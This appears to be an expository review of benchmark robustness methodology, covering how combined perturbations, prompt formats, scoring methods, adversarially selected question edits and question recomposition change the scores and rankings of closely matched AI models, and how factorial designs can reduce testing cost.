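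Biases that differ between versions don't cancel in the interaction score. Here they would add 0.69 (0.37 + 0.32 + 0.03 − 0.03), more than four times the largest interaction of any model. With so few ratings, the true figure could easily be zero, but the check can't rule out a bias large enough to reverse the sign of any model's interaction.

All four models have small negative scores on AlpacaFarm. LLaMA, for instance, lost 9.6 points to rewriting, 11.5 to heavy typos and 24.4 to both together, about three points more than the sum of the separate losses. The judge agreed with the human raters on only 69 of 96 comparisons, so an effect this small is also uncertain.

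### Two near-equal pairs of language models

GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 score within two points of each other on GSM8K. The table shows their accuracy with two of the eight styles and with typos at the highest rate.

| Version of the problems | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.8% | 95.5% | 1.3 |
| Typos | 91.0% | 88.9% | 2.1 |
| Arabic-informed style | 71.7% | 69.6% | 2.1 |
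| Arabic-informed style and typos | 64.6% | 62.5% | 2.1 |
| French-informed style | 87.4% | 85.7% | 1.7 |
| French-informed style and typos | 80.7% | 76.0% | 4.7 |

With the Arabic-informed style, the gap between the models is 2.1 points under either change alone and still 2.1 points under both together, although each model has lost about a third of its accuracy. Combining the changes therefore adds no information about which model to choose.

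With the French-informed style, the combination widens the gap to 4.7 points, whereas adding the separate drops would predict 2.5. This is the largest joint gap among the eight styles, so chance probably contributed to it. The excess of 2.2 points is also only about one standard error for a difference between two interaction scores on 1,000 items. Averaged over all eight styles, the joint gap is 2.9 points and the predicted gap is 2.6, so single-factor tests would have been an adequate guide for this pair.

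Qwen and LLaMA are the closer pair, with clean IFEval scores that differ by only 0.007. When perturbations are applied one at a time, both models score 0.502 after rewriting, and only heavy typos separate them, by 0.057.

Liu and colleagues don't report Qwen's and LLaMA's scores when the perturbations are combined. If the drops from the separate perturbations add up, Qwen would score 0.369 and LLaMA 0.319, a gap of 5.0 points. But the standard deviation of the interaction scores on IFEval is 5.4 points, so the actual gap could be much smaller or larger.

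### Prompts that no longer pose the same task

Human raters also compared 288 combined prompts with the originals. They counted the task as preserved if the prompt kept both the meaning and the key information. The task was preserved in 91.7% of prompts at the lowest typo rate, 79.2% at the middle rate and 70.8% at the highest.

Rewriting alone preserved the task in only 60.0% to 73.3% of prompts, depending on the style. The figures were higher when rewriting was combined with typos. Adding typos can't restore a task that rewriting has changed, so the difference probably comes from the choice of prompts. The check of the combination used 12 source prompts, while the check of rewriting alone used 45.

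Ruined prompts can create an interaction even in a model that is unaffected by style and spelling. Suppose rewriting and typos each ruin a third of the prompts, independently of each other, and the model gets every ruined prompt wrong and all the others right. Together, the two changes ruin 1/3 + 1/3 − 1/9, or 5/9, of the prompts. The separate drops add up to 67 points and the combined drop is 56, so the interaction score is +11.

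If both changes ruin the same third of the prompts, the score is +33. It becomes negative if the two changes together ruin enough prompts that neither ruins alone. The score could therefore be near zero because a positive effect from ruined prompts offsets a real superadditive effect.

The distortion is probably smaller in practice, because models correctly answer some prompts that raters would say no longer preserve the task. GPT-5.2 solved 91.0% of GSM8K problems at the highest typo rate, while raters found the task preserved in 63.3% of prompts at that rate across the six benchmarks. GSM8K prompts may have preserved the task more often than average, but a model can also guess what a garbled question was meant to ask.

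Ruined prompts shrink the gap between two models if both fail on them. A 10-point lead on intact prompts becomes about 7 points when only 70.8% of prompts are intact. If one model is better at guessing the original question, ruined prompts give it an advantage that a tester may or may not want to count as robustness. Liu and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis on prompts that preserve the task in every version, which would address both problems.

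### Damaged text, pictures and sound

*Modality Fault Lines* (Kang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested combinations of perturbations across different kinds of input. Its test suite, SCEval, has 273 multiple-choice questions, each with a soundtrack and either a video or an image. The suite damages the text in four ways, the pictures in seven and the sound in three, at severities of 10, 30, 50 and 70. For deleted words and muted sound, the severity is the percentage affected.

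The single-factor tests covered all 14 models. At severity 70, deleting words, shuffling words and adding visual noise each lowered scores by about 11 points on average, while muting or removing part of the soundtrack lowered them by about seven. The joint tests covered 29 combinations of factors for four models and 12 of those combinations for the other ten.

The paper's appendix compares the drop from each combination of deleted words, visual noise and muted sound with the sum of the separate drops at the same severities. On average, the combined drop was smaller than the sum. The main text describes damage across channels as "structured, not additive" and calls text with vision the most stable shared weakness. A reader could take this to mean that the perturbations make each other worse, which is the opposite of the average result.

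| Model | Text and pictures | Text and sound | Pictures and sound | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +7.5 | +6.8 | +8.7 | +10.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +11.5 | +12.8 | +12.4 | +22.6 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | +0.9 | +5.8 | +5.5 | +2.6 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | +5.5 | +6.0 | +8.7 | +11.6 |

All 16 averages are subadditive, although five are not statistically significant. This is compatible with the main text, because even a model's worst combination can produce a smaller drop than the sum of the separate drops. Gemini 3 Flash lost 9.0 points when 30% of the words were missing and 13.2 points under heavy visual noise, which add up to 22.1 before rounding. With both applied, it lost 10.8 points, the largest drop among its 29 combinations but smaller than the drop from the noise alone.

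None of the 29 combinations took Gemini 3 Flash below its worst single-factor score. Three did so for Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, by at most 1.1 points. On GSM8K, by contrast, models nearly always scored lower on the combined version of the problems than on either separate version.

Qwen's interactions between text and picture perturbations averaged +0.9, but some were large in each direction. Deleting 30% of the words lowered its score by 1.4 points and heavy noise lowered it by 3.3, but the two together lowered it by 10.6, an interaction of −5.9. When 70% of the words were missing and the noise was light, the interaction was +7.6. The first combination gave Qwen's worst result in the joint suite, although it would have looked fairly mild in single-factor tests.

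### Why did more damage to the text give a better score?

Under heavy visual noise, all 14 models were less accurate with 30% of the words missing than with 70% missing. The difference ranged from 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points and averaged 2.0. When words were deleted without visual noise, accuracy fell as more were removed, as expected, in the two models with published results at both levels. Qwen's accuracy was 72.2% with 30% missing and 64.1% with 70% missing.

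Kang and colleagues suggest that the models may change how much they rely on the question and the picture. A model may still treat a question as reliable if only a few words are missing, and so keep depending on it, but make more use of the picture when the text is obviously broken. Their experiment didn't test this possible explanation.

Two patterns in the results fit poorly with the idea that models rely more on the picture when the text is damaged. First, this reliance should help more when the picture is clearer, but in three of the four closely studied models, the advantage of the more damaged text was smaller under light image noise than under heavy noise. Second, with 70% of the words missing, all four models did 1.8 to 6.3 points better with noisy pictures than with clean ones, which relying more on the picture can't explain.

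A difference between the single-factor and joint runs could explain the second pattern, for example a difference in which words were deleted or which items received valid answers. Such a difference would also make the combinations look more subadditive than they are, because the joint scores would be too high relative to the separate ones. Rerunning both tests with the same items and the same deleted words would show whether this explanation is right.

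The agreement of 14 models is weaker evidence than 14 independent results would be, because several models belong to the same family and all of them answered the same small set of questions. Two percentage points is only five or six of the 273 questions, so quirks in a few damaged questions could shift every model's score in the same direction. The paper also states that this combination was the worst for all four closely studied models, but its table shows this only for Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen. The other two scored lowest when all three channels were damaged.

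### What discarded items do to the scores

Reviewers examined 19,944 damaged pictures and soundtracks and discarded about a fifth because people could no longer interpret them. This kept many impossible questions out of the test, but it removed some types of damage far more often than others. At severity 70, the reviewers discarded 83% of the pictures with covered areas and 56% of the muted soundtracks, but only 2% of the noisy pictures.

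Discarding items can raise a model's score if the remaining ones are easier. Suppose a model gets all of 50 easy questions right and half of 50 hard ones, for a clean accuracy of 75%. Muting changes none of its answers, but reviewers discard 30 of the hard questions, half of which the model had right. It now gets 60 of the remaining 70 right, or 86%, so muting appears to have improved its accuracy by 11 points.

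Some of SCEval's scores rise when perturbations are added. Qwen's accuracy rose from 73.6% on the clean items to 78.1% with light noise and some of the sound muted. For Gemini 3 Flash, muting 30% of the sound raised accuracy from 70.1% to 78.2% on questions that already had missing words and heavy noise. These gains more likely come from the selection of easier items than from any benefit of silence.

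A joint score that is too high raises the interaction score by the same amount, while a single-factor score that is too high lowers it. The two errors can partly cancel, but joint scores above clean accuracy suggest that selection made the combinations with sound look more subadditive. The +22.6 for Gemini 3 Flash is therefore a doubtful measure of how that model handles three kinds of damage. Selection should affect the scores for text and pictures less, since reviewers discarded few noisy pictures and did not filter the damaged text.

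In a separate check, the original answer was still defensible for 99.3% of clean items, 94.7% of items with the worst text damage, 92.4% with the worst visual damage and 88.5% with the worst combination of the two. The separate losses of 4.6 and 6.9 points add up to 11.5, close to the combined loss of 10.8. If the severities were comparable, items whose original answer was no longer defensible would add less than a point to the interaction score, far too little to explain the average score of +11.5.

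Kang and colleagues also compared models with people on items that still had a valid answer. Under the worst combination of text and visual damage, the models lost 12.0 points and people lost 3.2. Questions becoming harder for everyone therefore can't explain most of the models' drop.

### Near-equal multimodal models

Two of the four closely studied models, Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus and MiniCPM-o 4.5, score within one point of each other. Qwen has a clear lead under heavy noise alone, but the lead nearly disappears when words are also missing.

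| Condition | Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | MiniCPM-o 4.5 | Qwen's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 73.6% | 74.5% | −0.9 |
| 70% of words missing | 64.1% | 63.1% | +1.0 |
| Heavy noise | 70.4% | 65.4% | +5.0 |
| 70% of words missing, heavy noise | 65.9% | 65.1% | +0.8 |
| 30% of words missing, heavy noise | 63.0% | 63.5% | −0.4 |

Based on the separate drops, a tester would expect Qwen to lead by 6.8 points with 70% of the words missing and heavy noise, but the observed lead is 0.8 points. Someone choosing a model for noisy video would have some reason to prefer Qwen if the text is reliable, but little if the text is also damaged.

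But the evidence for this is weak. The two models' interaction scores differ by 6.0 points. With 273 items, the standard error of that difference would be about eight points if the eight scores used to calculate it were uncorrelated, and nearly six if each pair had a correlation of 0.5. The test may also have problems that affect the two models differently, such as the unexplained gains from adding noise.

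The same thing happens with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which have clean accuracies of 79.1% and 78.4%. Gemini 2.5 Pro leads by 7.5 points under heavy noise alone, but by an average of only 0.9 points across the four combinations of missing words and visual noise. Two of those combinations use light noise, so the two leads aren't directly comparable, but the results don't suggest that a joint test separates the pair better. The 7.5-point lead is also the largest among 14 single-factor tests and might not be statistically significant after correcting for that many comparisons.

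### Image classifiers trained on single corruptions

An older image experiment found larger differences. In *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness*, Mason, Sasaki and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers on clean images and on images with one of six corruptions (lower contrast, blur, random noise, inverted colours, a quarter turn or a swirl). They then tested the classifiers on 160 unseen combinations of these corruptions: all 30 ordered pairs, 40 sets of three, and 30 sets each of four, five and six. The images came from three datasets, one each of handwritten characters, common objects and faces.

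The study compared three ways of training. The first was ordinary training on all the images. The second, contrastive training, also trained the network to represent differently corrupted copies of an image in the same way. The third used a modular network, with a separate group of layers to undo the effect of each corruption.

All three methods came close to the best achievable accuracy on single corruptions, so a single-factor suite would have shown little difference between them. Their accuracy differed more on combinations. The modular network had the highest average accuracy for every dataset and number of corruptions except pairs of corruptions on faces, where contrastive training was just ahead. Overall, contrastive training was only slightly better than ordinary training.

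The result is limited evidence about near-equal models. The classifiers had trained on the single corruptions, which makes a tie near the maximum accuracy more likely than in a test of unfamiliar perturbations. The researchers also told the modular network, but not the other two, which corruptions each test image contained. They trained each method with three random seeds but chose one seed for the main results because it was the most instructive.

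With a different seed, the modular network did much worse on faces with combined corruptions. Mason and colleagues trace most of the variation between seeds to the position of the extra layers in the network. Changing the position could have little effect on accuracy with single corruptions but a large effect with combinations, so testing corruptions one at a time can fail to reveal large differences between versions of the same method.

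The ranking of methods also depends on how many corruptions are present. The researchers trained networks to turn each corrupted image back into a clean one before classifying it. This approach did relatively poorly on combinations of two or three corruptions but often beat all the other methods on larger combinations, so results from pairs would have poorly predicted the ranking on those.

Ordinary and contrastive training rarely did better than chance on images with five or six corruptions, and many of those images may have been unrecognizable to people too. This can't explain all the failures, though, because inverting colours and rotating an image remove no information, and neither method reached the best achievable accuracy on any pair of corruptions.

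Mason and colleagues also tried to predict these failures without testing the combinations. They measured how similarly parts of each network responded to the different single corruptions. Networks that responded similarly to all of them were generally no more accurate on combinations, although similarity and accuracy were positively correlated in one case, ordinary training on common objects. Similarity between a network's responses to a combination and to one of its single corruptions predicted accuracy, but measuring it requires the combined images.

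A later image study found that the gap under joint perturbations was mostly predictable from the gaps under separate ones. Ma (2026), in *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks*, trained classifiers to predict the next day's direction of the gold price from two pictures, a price chart and a grid of indicators. One classifier stacked the pictures before processing them, and the other processed them separately before combining the results. The perturbations were tiny pixel changes calculated to cause errors, which makes them a harsher test than ordinary noise.

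On a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, the classifiers scored 0.089 and 0.121 on clean pictures. The second classifier led by 0.075 when only the chart changed, by 0.178 when only the indicators changed, and by 0.245 when both changed. If each classifier's separate drops had added up, the lead with both changes would have been 0.221. Both classifiers were barely better than chance even on clean pictures, so the result is weak evidence about more capable models.

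## Do rankings of closely matched language models hold when the test configuration changes?

Rankings of closely matched language models often change with the test configuration, even when the questions stay the same. A single change to the prompt reordered six open-weight models in 63% of cases. Parupudi ran 12 models through the same multiple-choice test in 26 configurations and recorded which questions each model got right every time. The results clearly separate some models with equal scores, but they give weaker support to Parupudi's main argument about what determines rankings.

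### The fragility grid

The 12 open-weight models come from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, have 3 to 70 billion parameters, and are tuned to follow instructions. Each answered the same 3,679 four-option questions: 1,000 each from MMLU, HellaSwag and ARC (school science questions), and 679 from TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. The models always chose their most likely next word, so their answers did not vary randomly between runs.

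| Factor | Settings |
|---|---|
| Option order | The original order and five fixed shuffles |
| Prompt format | Four, with options labelled "A.", "(A)", "1." or "A)" and different instructions |
| Scoring method | Generation, or likelihood with either of two prompts |

In generation, the model writes up to eight tokens (words or pieces of words), and a program searches them for a letter or digit. In likelihood scoring, the prompt contains the question without the options. The program measures the probability the model assigns to each option's text as a continuation, averages it over tokens so that long options are not penalized, and picks the option with the highest average.

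Four formats and six option orders give 24 generation configurations. The likelihood prompts add only two more, because they don't list the options and so order can't affect them. Parupudi calls these 26 configurations a fragility grid. The baseline uses generation, plain letters and the original order.

Of the 26 configurations, one is the baseline and ten change a single factor: five change the order, three the format and two the scoring method. The other 15 change order and format together, so the grid covers joint changes in only two of its three factors.

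Accuracy varied widely across configurations. The top model in the baseline, gemma4-31b, scored 88.0% there, but its accuracy ranged from 30.6% to 88.6% across the grid. All-configuration accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right in every configuration, averaged 10.8% and never exceeded 21.5%.

### Which questions separate neighbouring models?

Parupudi ranked the models by baseline accuracy and compared each with the next one down, which gives 11 pairs. A question is stable for a pair if each model is either right in all 26 configurations or wrong in all 26. On any other question, at least one model flips between right and wrong. The baseline gap is the higher-ranked model's lead on stable questions plus its lead on flipping ones.

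For example, gemma4-31b leads llama3.3-70b by 176 questions. Only 75 questions are stable for both models, and Gemma leads by one on those. The other 175, or 99.4% of its lead, come from questions that flip for at least one of them.

One of the 11 pairs of neighbouring models is tied. In the other ten, flipping questions account for an average of 95.7% of the gap between the two models. On the stable questions, five pairs have identical results, four differ on a single question, and in two the differences cancel out. Parupudi concludes that the stable questions don't support the order of neighbouring models, and recommends comparing models on those questions.

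The ten pairs have an average of only 154 stable questions, or 4.2% of the test. Flipping questions make up the other 95.8%, so it is unsurprising that they account for 95.7% of the gap. They would account for about that much if the gap were spread evenly over the test. The paper has better support when the ten gaps are added up before dividing, because flipping questions then account for 99.7% of the total, compared with about 96% under an even spread.

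Even that excess is partly due to how a stable question is defined. A stable question can separate two models only if one is right all 26 times and the other is wrong all 26 times. A model that guesses is unlikely to be wrong every time. For example, a model that always answered "A" would be right at least once on every question, because each option comes first in at least one of the six orders.

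Parupudi acknowledges that the stable sets are small and claims only that these questions do not establish an order between neighbouring models, not that the models are equally capable. Another objection is that the questions on which models flip may simply be hard. Parupudi replies that questions a model always gets wrong count as stable, and that flipping is somewhat more common among the questions that best separate strong models from weak ones (a correlation of 0.28). This answers the objection for impossible questions, but not for moderately hard ones, on which a model may be close to changing its answer anyway.

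Comparing models only on stable questions also discards most of the evidence about robustness. Qwen3-14b is right in every configuration on about 790 questions and qwen3-32b on about 180. Only 151 questions are stable for both, and neither model leads on them. A question that one model always gets right and the other sometimes gets wrong counts as flipping, so the comparison excludes it, even though it helps show which model is more robust.

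### Four models in first place

Four of the 12 models come first in at least one configuration. Gemma4-31b wins 16 configurations by a median of 181.5 questions, and qwen3-14b wins eight by a median of 98.5. The other two narrowly win one likelihood configuration each, llama3.3-70b by one question and mixtral-8x7b by three. Mixtral is eleventh in the baseline, and Parupudi reports that it loses its only win if TruthfulQA is left out, which leaves three winners.

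Whether Gemma or qwen3-14b, the two main winners, ranks first depends largely on the prompt format. Gemma wins all 12 configurations with options labelled "A." or "(A)", and qwen3-14b wins all six with options labelled with digits. These two models are not closely matched, since Gemma leads by eight points in the baseline. With digits and the original order, Gemma's accuracy falls by at least 27 points.

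Such a large fall may have more to do with the format of the model's answers than with its ability to choose the right option. The plain-letter prompt includes the words "the letter only", while the digit prompt ends with "Answer (1-4):". A model that begins with a sentence of explanation could reach the eight-token limit before giving a digit, and the program would mark the answer wrong. Parupudi kept the program strict to avoid errors from loose matching, and suggests separating unreadable answers from wrong ones in future work.

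Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that most reported sensitivity to prompts comes from scoring methods such as likelihood scoring. They tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. On ARC-Challenge, the harder part of ARC, changing the answer labels from letters to numbers completely reversed the ranking of four open models under likelihood scoring. The average rank correlation between templates was 0.30 with this scoring, but 0.92 when the models wrote free answers and another language model judged them.

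That is strong evidence against large changes in ranking, but it doesn't settle the closest comparisons. Two of the four models, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B, averaged 82.6% and 83.5% with the judge, and each model's accuracy varied by about a point between templates. Swapping two neighbours in a ranking of four models lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8, so the average would be 0.92 if two templates disagreed about one neighbouring pair about 40% of the time. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the correlation for the same four models rose only from 0.15 to 0.50.

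Models with similar baseline scores also often changed order in the fragility grid. In the five pairs of adjacent models whose baseline scores were within 1.5 points of each other, the lower-listed model scored higher in 10 to 21 of the 26 configurations. In the six adjacent pairs with larger gaps, it scored higher in 0 to 12.

### Two closely matched pairs

Parupudi also reports how many questions each model gets right under every setting of one factor while the other factors stay at their baseline.

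| Right in | Configurations | qwen3-14b | qwen3-32b | llama3.1-8b | mixtral-8x7b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The baseline | 1 | 79.9% | 79.9% | 64.1% | 62.9% |
| Every option order | 6 | 66.2% | 66.2% | 43.4% | 41.1% |
| Every prompt format | 4 | 52.9% | 48.6% | 39.1% | 39.2% |
| Every scoring method | 3 | 47.0% | 17.2% | 36.3% | 37.0% |
| The whole grid | 26 | 21.5% | 4.8% | 15.8% | 12.2% |

The rows are not directly comparable because they require correct answers in different numbers of configurations. If a model had an independent 95% chance of answering correctly in each configuration, it would be correct in all of them 86% of the time with three configurations, but only 26% of the time with 26. So the values in the bottom row would be much lower than the others even if combining factors did no extra harm.

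Parupudi discusses this imbalance in the number of configurations when ranking the factors. Scoring method covers the fewest configurations, yet it has the lowest of the three single-factor scores for nine of the 12 models, so the imbalance can't explain why it is the most damaging factor. This argument works for comparing the single factors with each other, but not for comparing any of them with the whole grid.

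The two Qwen models are tied in the baseline and under changes of option order, but changing the scoring method separates them by almost 30 points. A tester could find this gap without a joint suite, but not by varying only the order. Over the whole grid, the gap is smaller in points (16.7), but the ratio between the scores is larger.

The result doesn't show that qwen3-14b would be better as a chatbot, since chatbot users read its written answers. Without the likelihood prompts, a gap of 4.3 points remains under changes of format. The format also determines which model is ahead. Qwen3-32b scores higher in all six orders with "(A)" labels, and qwen3-14b scores higher in all six with digits.

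The two models tied under option order, but the order still changed which questions Gemma4-31b got right. Although its accuracy stayed between 87.3% and 88.6% in all six orders with plain letters, it answered only 80.3% of questions correctly in all six. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) found a similar pattern in a Llama model. One prompting method made the model's accuracy much more even across answer positions than another did, but its answers flipped on more than half of the questions with either method.

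Llama3.1-8b and mixtral-8x7b look more like models that tie on single-factor tests and differ when factors combine. Their scores are within 2.3 points of each other on each factor but 3.6 points apart over the whole grid, where Llama gets about 30% more questions right. If the three factors acted independently, the models' single-factor scores would predict grid scores of 15.0% for Llama and 15.1% for Mixtral. The gap is too large to be explained by the choice of questions, since its standard error would be only 0.9 points even if the two models were never both right on the same question throughout the grid.

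However, the gap may not come from combining factors. The three factors may each cause Llama to fail largely the same questions but cause Mixtral to fail different ones. Mixtral would then have fewer questions that it always answers correctly, even if the 15 combined configurations caused no new failures. A tester could check this by using Parupudi's released question-by-question records to count the questions each model gets right in all 11 other configurations. If the gap already appears there, single-factor tests were enough to find it.

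Mixtral is also more accurate than Llama in 19 of the 26 configurations, and its worst score is higher (47.6% against 45.8%). Llama's lead in all-configuration accuracy therefore doesn't make it the better choice for someone who always uses one configuration.

### Does likelihood scoring belong in the grid?

Changing from generation to likelihood scoring in this grid also removes the options from the prompt, which can change the task. In *Models Know Models Best*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of prompt on 22 models. With lettered options in the prompt, the models averaged 63.6% on MMLU and 34.4% on HellaSwag. With the options hidden and scored by likelihood, they averaged 40.1% on MMLU and 70.8% on HellaSwag.

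Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to the questions. Continuing a passage, as in HellaSwag, resembles what language models learn to do in training. Many MMLU questions ask "Which of the following...?" and make little sense without the options. Hiding the options can therefore remove information that a question needs, so it is not always a valid perturbation. Requiring a right answer both with and without the options also penalizes a model on both kinds of question.

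*Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) had already objected that a model can't compare options it doesn't see, and that the results depend on how the tester corrects for option length. A hybrid format described in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) would avoid part of the problem by listing the options without labels and then scoring the full text of each one. Adding this format to the grid would let a tester separate the effect of hiding the options from that of scoring by likelihood, and combine likelihood scoring with different option orders.

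Some critics would not score chat models by probability at all. *Look at the Text* (2024) calls it "less appropriate" for models trained to follow instructions, because the most probable first token often doesn't match the answer the model then writes. On MMLU, Gemma-7b and Mistral-7b scored 50.8% and 53.6% when judged by their written answers, but 30.2% and 53.2% when judged by their first tokens, so the gap between them grew from 2.8 points to 23. *My Answer is C* (2024) reached a similar conclusion. Both papers examined the probability of the first token, whereas Parupudi scored the full text of each option, so their results don't directly apply to Parupudi's method. *My Answer is C* calls for more research on methods like Parupudi's.

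Parupudi replies that likelihood scoring is the default in widely used evaluation software, and that a reader who rejects it can drop two of the 26 configurations and see a smaller effect. Across the other 24, two different models still win, each by large margins in many configurations. The reply is a fair defence of the claim that the setup can determine which model ranks first on a leaderboard, but a weaker defence of the grid as a measure of robustness, since the largest difference between the two Qwen models depends on the two configurations a reader might drop.

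### Edits chosen to break one model

Every configuration in the fragility grid is one that testers commonly use. In *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025) instead used a program to search for rewordings of 285 MMLU questions that made a target model answer wrongly while the other models still answered correctly. In one test, the target was Qwen2-7B, which had scored 74% against 58% for the smaller Qwen2-1.5B. After the program replaced selected words, Qwen2-7B scored 58% and Qwen2-1.5B scored 62%.

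*Selective Perturbations as a Diagnostic for Benchmark-Based LLM Comparisons*, published in 2026, reports stronger effects on newer models. Edits chosen by a search to harm one model and spare others lowered the target's accuracy by 38 to 44 points when the target was Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen3.5-9B. The models that the search had to spare lost at most four points, and models not used in the search lost at most ten. When the search did not have to spare other models, its edits often harmed several models at once.

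These edits reveal real failures, but the size of the gap is weak evidence of which model is more robust. Suppose two models, X and Y, each answer 1,000 questions correctly. Each question has ten possible edits, and each edit has a 5% chance of breaking X's answer and an independent 5% chance of breaking Y's. If a tester picks one edit at random for each question, both models lose about five percentage points.

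Now suppose the tester looks at the results first and picks an edit that breaks X but not Y wherever there is one. A single edit does this with probability 0.05 × 0.95, or 4.75%. The chance that at least one of ten does is

1 − (1 − 0.0475)¹⁰ ≈ 38%

X's accuracy falls to about 62% and Y's stays at 100%, although the two models are equally robust. Searching for edits that break only Y would reverse the result. A test suite chosen after seeing the models can show a difference in robustness that doesn't exist, because it includes edits that happen to break one model and leaves out those that happen to break the other.

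The target models in the 2026 experiment may also have different weaknesses. Manual inspection suggested that Qwen3.5-9B failed more often when an edit replaced important subject terms, while milder changes such as near-synonyms and capitalization affected Gemma-3-12B. Replacing a subject term may also damage the question itself. A tester could check whether near-synonyms are a particular problem for Gemma by applying them to new questions without first checking which model they cause to fail.

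The way test questions are selected can unintentionally bias a comparison. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) removed the questions that were easy for one model and tested 18 models on the rest. The remaining questions were especially hard for models built from the same base as the filtering model, and changing the filtering model changed the ranking. Filtering also kept a disproportionate number of questions whose answers human annotators disagreed about.

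A developer can also change a model's rank by reporting the prompt that worked best during development. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) simulated this for embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. Giving one model its best prompt while leaving the others on their default prompts changed its rank. Someone promoting Mixtral could likewise choose the one configuration in the fragility grid where it ranks first instead of eleventh.

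### Changing the mix of questions

The order of near-equal models can also depend on which questions the benchmark includes. Zheng and Yang (2026) studied this in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, using existing answers to five benchmarks and ranking between 204 and 673 models on each. They did not alter the questions themselves, so the study does not test how models respond to such changes.

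Zheng and Yang used differential item functioning (DIF), an idea from educational testing. A question shows DIF if one group finds it harder than another group of equal ability does. The groups were five families of models: Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi. Zheng and Yang used each model's overall pattern of answers to predict how it would do on a question, then measured how far each family departed from the prediction. They kept the half of the questions with the smallest differences between families, and weighted them to preserve the original mix of subjects and difficulty.

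To avoid choosing questions to suit the models being ranked, they split the models by the accounts that published them. They selected questions using models from half of the accounts and ranked the models from the other half, then swapped the halves. For comparison, they made 1,000 random selections with the same number and mix of questions.

The table gives the share of model pairs that changed order. The two models in each pair came from different families and scored within one point of each other on the full benchmark.

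| Benchmark | Near-tied pairs | Reversed with low-DIF questions | Reversed with random questions (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 308 | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 2,226 | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 3,235 | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 4,533 | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 5,574 | 33.8% | 34.7% |

On the first four benchmarks, none of the 1,000 random selections of questions reversed as many pairs as the low-DIF questions did. On MMLU-Pro, the original order of a near-tied pair predicted the new order little better than chance. On WinoGrande, which tests what ambiguous words refer to, the low-DIF questions had no effect beyond that of random selection, which itself reversed about a third of the near-ties.

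Differences between model families explain only part of the excess reversals. Near-tied models from the same family also changed order more often with the low-DIF questions than with random questions, by about 10 percentage points on each of the four benchmarks. For models from different families, the excess was 7 to 18 points larger. No family gained consistently across benchmarks, and a check of the questions' content found no common theme. A different adjustment for ability gave the same pattern on the four benchmarks, with excess reversals of 7.5 to 23.1 points instead of 16.9 to 28.6. Zheng and Yang claim only that the original order of a near-tied pair often depends on which questions are included, not that the low-DIF questions give a better ranking.

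A substantial change in the questions reversed the order of only 2.5% to 4.2% of all pairs from different families, including those far apart. In the fragility grid, a typical change of configuration reversed about 29% of all pairs. The two figures come from different sets of models, and unreadable answers may have inflated the second, but changing the configuration can evidently reorder more of a ranking than substantially changing the questions.

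The two kinds of change can also reinforce each other. Developers sometimes shorten a benchmark by keeping the questions that best separate strong models from weak ones. Parupudi found that 96% of models, on average, flipped on the 100 questions that did this best, compared with 85% on the full test. An average of 5.7 models came first in at least one configuration on those 100 questions, up from four on the full test. Most of the increase came from having fewer questions, since 100 random ones gave an average of 5.1.

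## How can a joint suite be built without running every combination?

A tester can learn a good deal about combinations of factors without running most of them, but each way of choosing which ones to run has a drawback. The table compares six designs for five factors that are either on or off, such as typos or shuffled answer options.

| Design | Configurations | What it can estimate |
|---|---|---|
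| Single-factor suite | 6 | The drop from each factor alone |
| Full factorial (every combination) | 32 | Every effect, including interactions among three or more factors |
| Half fraction (a chosen half of the combinations) | 16 | Single and pair effects, if larger interactions are negligible |
| All single changes and pairs | 16 | Each single drop and each pair's interaction score |
| Covering array for pairs | 6 | No separate effects, but every pair of settings occurs at least once |
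| Random sample | Any number | Average accuracy over all the combinations |

### Full and fractional factorial designs

With three on/off factors, a full factorial design has eight configurations. *Effect Aliasing in Observational Studies* (2024) lists the seven effects that can be estimated from them: one for each factor, one for each of the three pairs, and one for all three together. Each estimate uses all eight configurations. For example, the effect of typos is the average score of the four configurations with typos minus the average of the four without. If the chance errors in the scores are independent, this difference has half the standard error of the difference between one configuration with typos and the clean one. But it averages over the settings of the other factors, so it doesn't measure the drop from typos alone.

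A fractional factorial design runs only a chosen subset of the combinations. For example, a tester with three factors (blur, low contrast and noise) might test an image classifier on four of the eight combinations.

| Configuration | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Clean | 90% |
| Blur and low contrast | 80% |
| Blur and noise | 70% |
| Low contrast and noise | 70% |

Noise may lower accuracy more than blur or low contrast does. If blur and low contrast each lower it by 5 points, noise lowers it by 15, and the drops add up, these four scores would result. But the scores would be the same if each factor lowered accuracy by 10 points and blur and low contrast had an interaction score of +10, because they make the classifier fail on many of the same images. The design can't separate an effect of noise from an interaction between blur and low contrast, so statisticians call the two effects aliased. *Causal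 Inference for Multiple Treatments using Fractional Factorial Designs* (2019) shows that in a four-run design of this kind, each factor's effect is aliased with the interaction of the other two. Running noise alone would distinguish the two cases, since accuracy would be 75% in the first and 80% in the second.

Running a larger fraction of the combinations makes the aliases less troublesome. *Design of Experiments for Screening* (2015) describes how to test four factors in eight runs. This amounts to running every combination of three factors and switching on the fourth whenever an odd number of the others are on. Single-factor effects are then not aliased with pair interactions, but each pair's interaction is still aliased with that of the other two factors.

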